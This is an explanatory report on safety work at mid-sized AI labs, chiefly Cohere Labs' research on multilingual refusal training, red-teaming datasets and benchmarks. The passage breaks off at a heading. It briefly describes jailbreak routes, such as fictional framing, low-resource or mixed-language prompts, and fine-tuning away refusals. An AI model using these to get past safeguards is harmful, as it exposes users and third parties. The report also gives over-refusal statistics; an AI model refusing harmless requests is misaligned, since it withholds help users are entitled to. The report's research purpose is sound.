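# Safety research and safety staffing at mid-sized AI labs

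## Which companies are mid-sized AI labs, and what counts as safety work there?

A mid-sized AI lab is a company or corporate institute that trains its own general-purpose language models but is much smaller than the leading developers in staff, computing power or model-building budget. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own. Most public discussion of AI safety concerns the leading developers, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Mid-sized labs also sell models to banks, manufacturers and government offices, and their models can likewise give dangerous advice, state falsehoods as fact, or help someone commit a crime. These labs include Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver and LG AI Research in South Korea, and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

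| Lab | Country | Owner or main backers | Total headcount | Current models | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Private investors; Schwarz Group has pledged €500 million | Over 1,000 including Aleph Alpha (September 2026) | Command family | Businesses, governments, public administrations |
| Mistral AI | France | Private investors, among them Samsung and ASML | No confirmed figure | Mistral Medium 3.5 and Small 4 (on its list of latest models, September 2026) | Large companies such as Airbus, ASML and HSBC |
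| AI21 Labs | Israel | Private investors, among them Nvidia and Google | About 70 (since May 2026) | Jamba Large 1.7 and Jamba2 Mini; model sales discontinued | Companies that want to tune AI agents or train their own models |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed internet company | No confirmed figure for model-building staff | HyperCLOVA X family | Its own search and shopping services; Korean businesses |
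| LG AI Research | South Korea | LG Group | No confirmed figure | EXAONE family | Other LG companies |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Private investors, among them Schwarz Group | About 200 (2026) | Pharia family | Governments and regulated industries |

Headcount is the least reliable column in this table. Naver runs a search engine, a shopping platform and a payments business, so its total headcount would be almost useless for estimating the size of the group that builds HyperCLOVA X. LG AI Research is an institute inside a conglomerate, and some of the people who adapt its models may work for other LG companies.

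"Mid-sized" also covers a wide range of revenues. Mistral expected its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. According to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, Cohere's was $240 million in 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show revenue of less than €1 million. The companies are all smaller than the leading labs and sell mainly to organisations. Their customers affect the kind of safety work they do, since a bank that buys a model cares more about wrong answers and leaked records than about what a teenager might ask a chatbot.

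### The changes of 2026

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and they signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The merged firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the firm will employ more than 1,000 people. Roughly 200 of them are from Aleph Alpha, though the company's announcement did not break down the total. Both firms describe the deal as a merger, but a source told BetaKit, the Canadian technology outlet that published Riehl's report, that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha. At signing, the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected it to close later in 2026. They remain separate until then, and Aleph Alpha has published all its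 work so far as an independent company.

Two terms of the deal affect research. Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder and co-chief research officer, will become chief research officer of the whole company, so someone from the smaller partner will set the research agenda. Schwarz Group, the German retail conglomerate that owns Lidl and already holds shares in Aleph Alpha, will put in €500 million and supply computing capacity through its cloud business.

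Aleph Alpha had by then partly moved away from building models. Marchandon says the company stepped back from frontier models, the most capable ones, and turned to software for integrating AI into organisations. Its co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, gave a somewhat different account in ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*, saying the company had focused more over the past year on specialised language models for governments and regulated industries. The accounts are compatible, since a specialised model can be small, but neither describes a firm that competes on general-purpose models.

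Mistral, by contrast, announced on 8 September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion in 2025. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity as co-leaders, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested again after buying an 11 per cent stake in 2025. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Mint that the company plans to train "bigger and faster models" and to own far more of its computing capacity. Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, links the funding to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Mistral may outgrow the label "mid-sized" within a few years, but in September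 2026 it was still a fraction of the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times.

In May 2026, AI21 Labs announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling models, which it said "are not a sufficient source of income on their own" (Globes, *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*). It planned to focus entirely on Maestro, its system for managing AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps). Globes' *מפטרת ומשנה מסלול*, a Hebrew analysis published the same week, attributed the company's trouble to its distance from Silicon Valley, fierce competition, and its never having raised the billions needed to buy its own computing clusters. Nebius, a cloud company, had signed a letter of intent to buy AI21, but the two sides called off the purchase.

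The co-founder Amnon Shashua, who also runs the driver-assistance firm Mobileye, left soon afterwards. אורבך (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, reported on 7 July that Shashua had told AI21 he intended to leave the company and its board. *AI21 Labs on track at last?*, a November 2026 Globes interview with the two remaining founders, puts his departure in June. By November the business had changed again. Maestro was no longer the main product, and AI21 was taking open models made by others, including Nvidia, and training them further on its clients' data and procedures. One client, the Israeli company Alice, protects AI developers against malicious use of their agents.

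AI21 Labs fitted the definition of a mid-sized lab when it did its published work, but fitted it poorly by late 2026. In a May 2026 copy of its documentation, the newest models are Jamba2 Mini and Jamba 3B, both from January, and the largest is Jamba Large 1.7, from July 2025. The company's layoffs fell mainly on marketing, sales, operations and product staff, along with several AI developers. It is impossible to infer from the total number of layoffs how much safety expertise the company lost, because someone who tested models for harmful answers could have worked on a product team or a research team.

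### Cohere Labs and Cohere

Two groups at Cohere publish research. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, called Cohere For AI until 2025, writes academic papers, often with collaborators at universities and in a worldwide volunteer community. It also built the Aya models, which are designed to work well in many languages. The commercial teams build the Command models that customers pay for, and publish technical reports on how the models were trained and tested, as well as documentation for users.

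Outsiders can easily confuse Cohere Labs' research with Cohere's product work, partly because Cohere has distributed research copies of its Command models through the Cohere Labs account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If an Aya paper shows that a training method reduces harmful answers in Hindi, it does not follow that Cohere used the method on Command. A Command technical report describes the system that businesses use, but Cohere sells that system and chooses which tests to publish. The academic papers tend to give more detail about method, and anyone can try to repeat the work on the released models.

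### Kinds of safety work

People in the field use "safety" for at least seven kinds of work. The most familiar is preventing harmful answers, such as those that encourage self-harm, insult an ethnic group or explain how to make a bomb. Security against misuse is similar but assumes an adversary, who may disguise a forbidden request so that the model fails to recognise it (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in a web page so that a model reading the page sends a user's files to a stranger (prompt injection).

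Factual reliability concerns hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Companies usually address this with grounded generation, in which the model answers from documents the customer supplies and often cites them. Researchers disagree about whether this is safety work or ordinary product quality. Fairness across languages covers two problems. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers hardly tested, and a test written to detect American stereotypes will miss Korean ones.

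Explainability research looks for methods that show which inputs or internal features led a model to an output, such as marking the sentence in a contract that produced a particular summary. Governance research studies rules and institutions instead of models. Its questions include whether a law should impose extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and what records developers should keep of their training data's sources. The last kind deals with loss of control, where systems deceive the people testing them or resist correction, and catastrophic misuse, where systems give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

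These kinds of work need to be counted separately because success in one is little evidence of success in another, and progress in one sometimes sets another back. A model that becomes more accurate about chemistry is more useful to a student but also to a poisoner, unless something else stops it from answering the poisoner. A lab with twenty papers on hallucination and none on misuse has a real research record, but a single count of "safety papers" would hide the lack of misuse research. Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's models, and their number at any lab depends heavily on whether the count includes people who work on factual accuracy. Staff who protect the company's own servers or handle legal compliance also do necessary work, but they don't count as safety staff.

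This report does not count "sovereign" AI as safety work, though the two are easily confused because companies describe them in similar terms. Cohere, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all sell sovereign AI, meaning systems that a customer can run on infrastructure under its own control and its own country's law. In its press release on the merger, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", and its chief executive Aidan Gomez spoke of AI that is "secure and governable enough to trust". These claims concern who holds the data and which government can cut off access. A hospital may have good reason to care about both, but moving a model from a server in Virginia to one in Berlin does not change how likely it is to invent a drug dose.

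### Training and testing methods

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, from which it learns to continue whatever text it receives. At that stage, it does not reliably refuse any request. If a user asks for a message that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank PIN, the model may write one, because its training text contained many persuasive messages. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to avoid harmful answers. After that, the model should decline the same request, and might offer to explain how to recognise such a fraud.

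Two methods recur in the labs' technical reports. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with the desired answers. A person or another model writes the developer's preferred reply to the request for the fraudulent message, and training adjusts the model to make that reply more likely. After many thousands of such examples, the model will usually also decline frauds that none of them mentioned, but the developer has to test how well this carries over to a new language or an unusual phrasing.

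Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products to mix for a stronger effect, one answer might name a mixture that releases toxic gas, while the other warns against mixing and suggests a safe product. An annotator marks the second as better, and training raises its probability relative to the first. SFT shows a model only what to do, whereas DPO also shows it a plausible answer to move away from. Developers usually apply DPO after SFT, once the model gives sensible replies that can be compared. Both methods depend on their examples. If these are all in English and concern American law, the procedure itself will not add other languages or legal systems.

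Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. If a model refuses to explain how to steal a car, a tester might ask for a film scene in which a thief explains it to an apprentice, or ask the question in Welsh. Testers often report the share of attempts that succeed, which depends as much on their skill and patience as on the model. A low share from a short list of old tricks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

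A low figure can also come from a model that refuses too much. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a computer process and the model replies that it cannot assist with violence. A useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test made up only of dangerous requests. A convincing safety evaluation therefore reports how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, with both rates measured on the same version of the model.

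A moderation classifier is a model, separate from the language model, that labels inputs or outputs as harmful so that an application can block or log them. If a customer writes in an insurer's chat window that he will hurt himself, the classifier can label the message as self-harm, and the application can show a helpline number and alert an employee before the language model responds. The operator can make the classifier stricter for a children's service or looser for a police archive without retraining anything. The classifier protects only the applications that run it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, and can also remove much of the model's own tendency to refuse with some further training.

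## How did Cohere Labs make the Aya models safer in many languages?

Cohere Labs published the first Aya model in February 2024. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and follows instructions in 101 languages. According to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), about 3,000 independent collaborators in 119 countries contributed to Aya, and their work included more than 200,000 examples that people wrote or checked in 65 languages.

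In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested the model without safety training on openly malicious requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. Speakers of those languages judged 89–90% of its answers harmful. Earlier studies suggested that safety training in English alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. But nobody had a collection of good refusals in 101 languages, and writing one by hand would have been expensive.

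### Safety context distillation

The researchers first tried a preamble, an instruction placed before the user's request. With it, they instructed the model to check whether the request was harmful and, if so, to explain that it does not engage with such requests. They translated the preamble with NLLB, an open machine-translation system, and added it to prompts from AdvBench, a collection of plainly malicious instructions. Aya then rejected 88% of the prompts on average, with the lowest rates in Scottish Gaelic (72%) and Hindi (77%).

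The preamble had side effects, though. Earlier work had shown that preambles cause over-refusal. The Aya team found that theirs raised the probability of toxic text about racial and gender groups by around 19% when the model completed open-ended sentences, apparently because an instruction full of words like "toxic" and "illegal" made it more likely to write about violence and crime. They also noticed that many refusals included a claim to be a model trained by Cohere. Command had written some of Aya's training answers, and Aya seemed to have learned to refuse from them.

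This suggested that one model could teach another to refuse through training data alone, which safety context distillation does deliberately. The team took 1,360 harmful prompts per language from two collections, AdvBench and XSafety, and machine-translated them into the languages that neither covered. They gave each prompt, with the preamble in front, to an early version of Aya that served as the teacher, and it generated a reply in the language of the prompt. Then they removed the preamble and paired the reply with the bare prompt, so the desired answer to a Bengali request for help with blackmail would be a refusal in Bengali. They mixed these pairs into the ordinary fine-tuning data at a weight of 3% and trained the model on the mixture. The resulting model, Aya Safe, refuses harmful requests without the preamble.

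The team held back 120 AdvBench prompts per language for testing. Human annotators counted an answer as harmful if it stayed on topic and gave the user something to act on. Harmful answers fell from 89–90% to between 4% and 11%, with the highest rate in Hindi. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged answers in 11 languages and rated an average of 5% of the student's answers harmful, compared with 12% for the teacher with its preamble. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on 93% of the answers they both judged.

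Those are large reductions on an easy test. The held-out prompts came from one of the two collections that had supplied the training prompts, and the researchers left skilled jailbreaks out of scope. People checked the answers in only three of the 101 languages. GPT-4 judged 65% of the untrained model's Zulu answers and 71% of its Scottish Gaelic answers harmful, well below the rates for English, Arabic and Hindi. The researchers attribute the lower rates to Aya being worse at those languages, and so less able to give a malicious user correct, usable help. A weak model can therefore look safe, a problem that also affects much of the later work on multilingual safety.

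Safety training somewhat reduced Aya's general quality. Aya Safe scored 0.2 to 3.2 points lower than the original model on the general benchmarks. When people compared answers to 200 ordinary prompts, they preferred the original model in 36% of cases and Aya Safe in 28%, and called the rest ties. The researchers checked the English and Turkish answers for over-refusal and found only one arguable case, a refusal to give harmless financial advice. Annotators complained more about the style of the refusals, which were repetitive and very apologetic.

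### The Aya red-teaming dataset

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages (English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino) to write harmful prompts. Prompts translated from English would miss insults that exist only in Filipino or grievances that make sense only in Russia. The writers worked from a list of nine categories, including hate speech, self-harm, harassment and incitement to violence. None covers weapons of mass destruction or computer attacks. The Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, between 782 and 1,009 per language, each with an English translation that the writer made without Google Translate.

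Each writer also labelled the harm as global or local. A global harm is one that people everywhere would recognise, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. To recognise a local harm, a reader needs to know the culture, its history or its slang. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. A judge who did not know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out might take the question for idle curiosity. The guidelines for annotators included a Persian example in which a mother calls her child a little monkey. This is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian, so the prompt counts as local. Under the guidelines, a question about consuming marijuana also counts as local, because many countries allow it.

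About a third of the prompts (34%) carry the local label, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Arabic speakers probably face more culture-specific harms than their share suggests. The guidelines warn that writers got this label wrong in many earlier submissions, and different groups of writers may have applied it differently. Small numbers of annotators make this worse, because the label depends on what each annotator knows about local culture. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that a few people often produce most of the material for a language, including in Aya's collection of example answers. They point out that French annotations might reflect France while neglecting Québec and Senegal.

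### Making the training data

Seven thousand prompts were too few for training, and DPO needs pairs of answers, which the native speakers had not written, so the team used language models to generate more prompts and the answer pairs. They started with 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ model rephrase them and write variations. Command R+ and the larger Aya 23 model each answered every prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better of the two answers. This produced 5,457 safety examples. Cohere's terms of use forbid training other models on Command R+ output, so the researchers needed an exception from the company.

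They also prepared general-purpose pairs to keep the model useful. To make these, they used NLLB to translate 10,000 examples from an English preference dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared the translation of the original preferred answer with a new answer that Command R+ wrote directly in the target language. It usually chose the new answer (79.8% of the time in Spanish and 74.3% in French), but in Hindi it chose the translation 57.2% of the time. The main experiments used a mixture of 35,457 examples, about 15% of which concerned safety. This is closer to how a company would train a product than using harmful prompts alone.

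All this training started from an older checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23. The experiments covered six of the eight languages, because Aya 23 does not support Serbian or Filipino. The model learned directly from few of the original human judgements. Native speakers supplied the seeds, but Command R+ generated more examples from them, and GPT-4 was used to select the answers the model should imitate, including on local harms that GPT-4 may assess poorly.

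### The DPO objective

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_+|x)$, which falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable. DPO also needs a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. For any answer $y$, let

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_+) - r(y_-)]\big)$$

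Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model. The log-ratio $r(y)$ is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given change in probability counts. Aakanksha and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 and chose 0.1.

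One Hindi prompt in the dataset is a request for ways to threaten Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school. Suppose $y_+$ is a refusal explaining that Dalit children have a right to education, $y_-$ is a list of threats, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −42 and −38, respectively. (A whole answer has a tiny probability because it is the product of the probabilities of its words, each below 1.) The reference model is then $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to write the threats as the refusal.

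At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If, after some training, the log-probability of $y_+$ has risen to −40 and that of $y_-$ has fallen to −43, then $r(y_+) = -40-(-42) = 2$ and $r(y_-) = -43-(-38) = -5$. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2-(-5)) = 0.7$. Since $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.668$, the loss has dropped to about 0.403. The model is now about 20 times as likely to refuse as to write the threats.

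With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change would have given $\sigma(3.5)$ and a loss of only 0.03. Training would then have pushed this pair only slightly further, so a larger $\beta$ tends to keep a model closer to where it started. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the refusal had fallen to −45 and the threats to −48, the difference would still be 7 and the loss still 0.403, although the refusal would be less likely than before. DPO therefore does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable.

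### Results of the comparison

Aakanksha and colleagues compared SFT on preferred answers, SFT on answers picked at random from each pair, DPO applied directly to the base model, and DPO applied after SFT. GPT-4 judged whether answers were harmful and, on ordinary prompts, whether they were better than the base model's. The harm figures below come from the dataset's English prompts and their machine translations, so the questions were the same in every language. Translation quality is measured on FLORES, a standard benchmark where higher scores are better.

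| Training | Harmful answers | Wins against base model | Translation out of English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.3% | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| SFT, random answers | 21.0% | 58.8% | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| SFT, preferred answers | 13.6% | 67.4% | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| DPO without SFT | 22.4% | 48.0% | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| DPO after SFT | 14.2% | 71.0% | 25.7 | 29.5 |

The authors concluded that DPO after SFT strikes the best balance between safety and general quality, but most of the safety gain came from SFT. Adding DPO raised the win rate by under four points and slightly increased the number of harmful answers. It also lowered translation scores by three to four points, beyond the drop SFT had already caused. The authors attribute the translation losses to a lack of translation examples in the training data, which a developer could add. Based on these results, SFT on carefully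 chosen answers would be the better choice for someone who cared only about preventing harmful answers.

On the prompts native speakers wrote, DPO after SFT cut harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French. The authors claim in the paper's introduction that the reduction was at least 37% in every language, which doesn't match the French result. They suggest that languages with less material in the base model's training had more room to improve. In French, answers to prompts about local harms got worse, and the authors could not explain why.

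They also tested whether training on one kind of harm helps with the other. A model trained only on global harms gave harmful answers to 10.7% of local prompts, about the same as a model trained on both kinds (10.6%), which is good evidence of transfer. Oddly, a model trained only on local harms did best on both kinds of prompt. It gave harmful answers to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 12.9% of global prompts for the model trained on both. Transfer alone doesn't explain this, because adding global examples should not have made the results worse. The differences were much smaller with SFT alone, so the finding may depend on how DPO happened to behave with this mixture.

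GPT-4 rated fewer answers harmful than native speakers did. Native speakers who assessed answers to a sample of 100 prompts found 56.7% of the base model's answers harmful, where GPT-4 had found 30.8%. The figures were 30.5% and 14.4% for DPO after SFT, and 25.6% and 11.2% for SFT. The paper describes the agreement between GPT-4 and people as high, but it was 67% for the base model and about 80% for the two best trained models. The training clearly worked, since DPO after SFT cut harmful answers by 46% on the human figures, but that model still gave harmful answers to about three in ten of these prompts.

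### Toxic text that nobody asked for

Training a model to refuse malicious requests does little to reduce offensive text in its replies to harmless ones. Üstün and colleagues had Aya and Aya Safe continue harmless sentence openings in 14 languages, 25 times each, and scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. The most toxic continuation scored an average of 22% for Aya and 24% for Aya Safe, so safety context distillation made no real difference. All the models they tested received much higher toxicity scores in German and Portuguese than in the other languages. Üstün and colleagues cautioned that Perspective may be biased, since other researchers had found that it rates German text as more toxic than English or Italian text.

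Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues worked directly on reducing toxicity. Offensive language changes over time, and older methods for suppressing it are hard to keep up to date because they often need large changes to a model's parameters or a lot of computation. Peppin and colleagues describe Pozzobon's *Goodtriever* (2023) as a continual learning method that keeps reducing toxicity as the kinds of toxic text change. Her team's *From One to Many* (2024) extended the work to nine languages. According to Aakanksha and colleagues, it compared fine-tuning with retrieval-augmented methods, which use a store of example texts while the model writes, and examined how translation quality and transfer between languages affected the results.

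### How large is the language gap?

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) from Brown University and Cohere Labs measured how much safety research deals with languages other than English. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They read nearly 300 papers, discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded the languages and topic of the rest. On samples that two people labelled independently, agreement was high, averaging at least 0.80 in every category.

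They found 118 papers from 2024 on English alone and 35 on other languages or several at once, up from six and one in 2020. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Papers usually covered smaller languages only alongside many others. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that they were about English, whereas all the papers on other or multiple languages named the languages they covered.

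The authors say that the gap is widening, and in absolute numbers it grew from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But papers that went beyond English made up 19% of the total in 2020–2022 and 23% in 2024, so multilingual work roughly kept pace with a fast-growing field. The search terms may also have missed some multilingual work, because a paper on hate speech in Arabic might not use the word "safety" in its abstract.

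Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models near the top of the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena whose makers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in more than one. Even when developers test several languages, an average score can hide a failure in one of them. In an earlier ten-language test, ChatGPT scored higher than Google's PaLM-2 on average (85.6 against 82.2 for harmlessness) but lower in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the worst score along with the average, and Cohere Labs has since done so for its own models.

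Peppin and colleagues argue that the gap between languages keeps widening because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models and use models to judge the results. Both methods work best in languages that models already handle well. Speakers of other languages may then get harmful answers by accident, and people with bad intentions can use those languages to get around safeguards. They observe that the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, the EU's process for drafting a code of practice for AI developers, and other international efforts barely mention language. They recommend public money for test sets, long-term support for annotators in endangered languages, more computing power for researchers in poorer regions, and disclosure by developers of which languages they have tested. Cohere, whose staff wrote much of the paper, sells multilingual models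 and would benefit from some of these measures, but that doesn't weaken the case for disclosure.

As evidence of harm, Peppin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in languages with little training text. The first Aya model had shown the opposite pattern for harm, with fewer harmful answers in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Both results make sense if the gap comes from safety training rather than from language itself. GPT-4 had learned to refuse mostly in a few large languages, while the first Aya had not been trained to refuse in any. Üstün and colleagues explained the difference between their results and earlier ones in much the same way.

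### Tiny Aya

Cohere Labs applied several of these lessons in Tiny Aya, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a phone. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., 2026) describes five models with 3.35 billion parameters each. One is the base model, which has had no safety training. Tiny Aya Global covers 70 languages evenly, while Earth favours Africa and West Asia, Fire favours South Asia, and Water favours Europe and Asia-Pacific.

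Most of the safety training happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For part of the training data, three large models answered each prompt, and Cohere's Command A, instructed to write only safe and helpful responses, combined the best parts of their answers into one. Tiny Aya therefore learned what counts as safe from Command A, much as Aya Safe had learned from its teacher. The team then gave Tiny Aya Global a short round of preference training, limited so that users could adapt the model easily.

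Training for one region can weaken refusals elsewhere. To limit this, the team merged each regional model with the global one. Merging combines the parameters of two models without further training. In the simplest method, each new parameter is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the two original models, so 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other would become 0.4 with equal weights. Merging raised the share of safe answers in all three regional models.

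The team measured the result with MultiJail, which contains harmful prompts in ten languages, and XSTest, an English test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as asking where to find a murder of crows. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe answers, mean | Safe answers, worst language | Unsafe requests not refused (English) | Harmless requests refused (English) |
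|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 91.1 | 87.0 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 87.8 | 77.5 | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| Tiny Aya Fire | 90.0 | 78.1 | 15.0 | 10.4 |
| Tiny Aya Water | 89.7 | 82.9 | 19.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma3-4B (Google) | 88.7 | 79.9 | 44.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 85.8 | 1.6 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 88.6 | 53.7 | 35.5 | 2.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B (Mistral) | 66.2 | 19.5 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
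| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 36.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 | 0.8 |

Salamanca and colleagues call Tiny Aya Global the safest model of the group, and its consistency across languages is impressive. The comparison with Qwen3-4B needs care, though, because Qwen's very low worst score comes from Swahili, where 91% of its answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. In the other nine languages, Qwen averaged about 95% safe answers, against about 91% for Tiny Aya Global. The developers also describe Tiny Aya's over-refusal rate as slightly higher than its competitors', but at 10.4% it is nearly three times Gemma's. Its rate in other languages is unknown because XSTest covers only English.

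Another weakness is that Cohere's own model, Command A, rated the safety of the MultiJail answers. Command A had shaped the answers used to train Tiny Aya, so it may have rated responses like its own as safe and missed some harms. The team chose it because it reflected their safety priorities and, they found, generalised well enough across languages to rate answers without translation. Ratings by native speakers, like those that revealed GPT-4's leniency in 2024, would be more convincing.

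Volunteers have since tested the safeguards in ways the developers had not. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, one of them describes how seven people gave Tiny Aya Global harmful prompts that mixed two languages, as bilingual speakers often do. Cohere supplied a mentor and computing credits. The model scored 96% if every answer that was not clearly harmful counted as safe, but it refused only 66% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it was confused, and replied in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise, or wrote something incoherent. The volunteers argue that confused answers offer no lasting protection, because a better model would understand the request and might comply. They don't claim that the confused answers themselves are dangerous.

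The same volunteers found that further training on harmful data weakened Tiny Aya's safeguards, though how much depended greatly on the training settings. Any open-weight model carries this risk, but it matters more when the makers encourage people to adapt the model. The results are preliminary. The team was still checking additional language pairs, and it used a model to sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and confusion. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) features the project and accepts its main point, that tests in one language at a time can miss failures when people mix languages.

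### Does safety training carry over between languages?

Cohere Labs' experience with Tiny Aya suggests that refusals learned in English don't work in every language. Salamanca and colleagues found their models safest in languages for which the SFT data included examples, and concluded that a model needs training examples of safe answers in Swahili to behave safely in Swahili. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* cannot settle whether refusals carry over between languages, because it tests its model in six languages and trains it in all of them. It does cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which DPO on English data alone reduced toxic text in other languages. Reducing toxic text may be easier than teaching refusals, since a model can avoid an insult without working out what the user intends to do.

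Another group of volunteers looked inside Tiny Aya after it had learned unsafe behaviour in one language, to see whether the behaviour carried over to others. According to Cohere, they found internal patterns linked to the behaviour that seemed to generalise to other languages, much more strongly for some language pairs than for others. Even harmless training can affect refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 357 models, tests safety in nine languages, and reports that the effects were most acute after a single pass through the new data. A company that adapts a model to its own Portuguese documents, for example, should therefore repeat the safety tests in other languages as well as in Portuguese.

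A safety gap between languages remains in widely used models from other developers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports one in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, after a test in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The researchers started with 100 harmful requests but dropped the quarter that concerned copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, and counting that inability as safety would have been a mistake. The test still relied on machine-translated prompts and a small model as judge, and Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or become meaningless. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses a more laborious method, in which native speakers read the answers of three open-weight models and note problems with safety,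 fluency and understanding.

The gap also seems to depend on how capable a model is. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests how models respond to children in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Two small Llama models did much worse in Urdu than in English on all five measures, which included emotional support and setting boundaries as well as safety. Results for stronger models, among them Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, varied less between languages. This may be a problem for small models such as Tiny Aya, which are partly meant for people who can't run large ones. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters, and reports that it is much stronger in the languages with the most training text than in those with little or a moderate amount. The paper measured linguistic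 ability, not safety. But if Tiny Aya understands some of its 70 languages poorly, its results in the ten languages of MultiJail are a doubtful guide to how it handles harmful requests in the other 60.

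## What did Cohere Labs find about leaderboards, training data and compute thresholds?

Cohere Labs has also studied how the AI industry ranks its models, what terms apply to its training data, and how governments decide which models to regulate. This work does not make any model refuse a harmful request, and people disagree about whether it counts as safety research. But customers and regulators rely on rankings, data records and legal thresholds when they judge developers. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere Labs until 2025, worked on all three.

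### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

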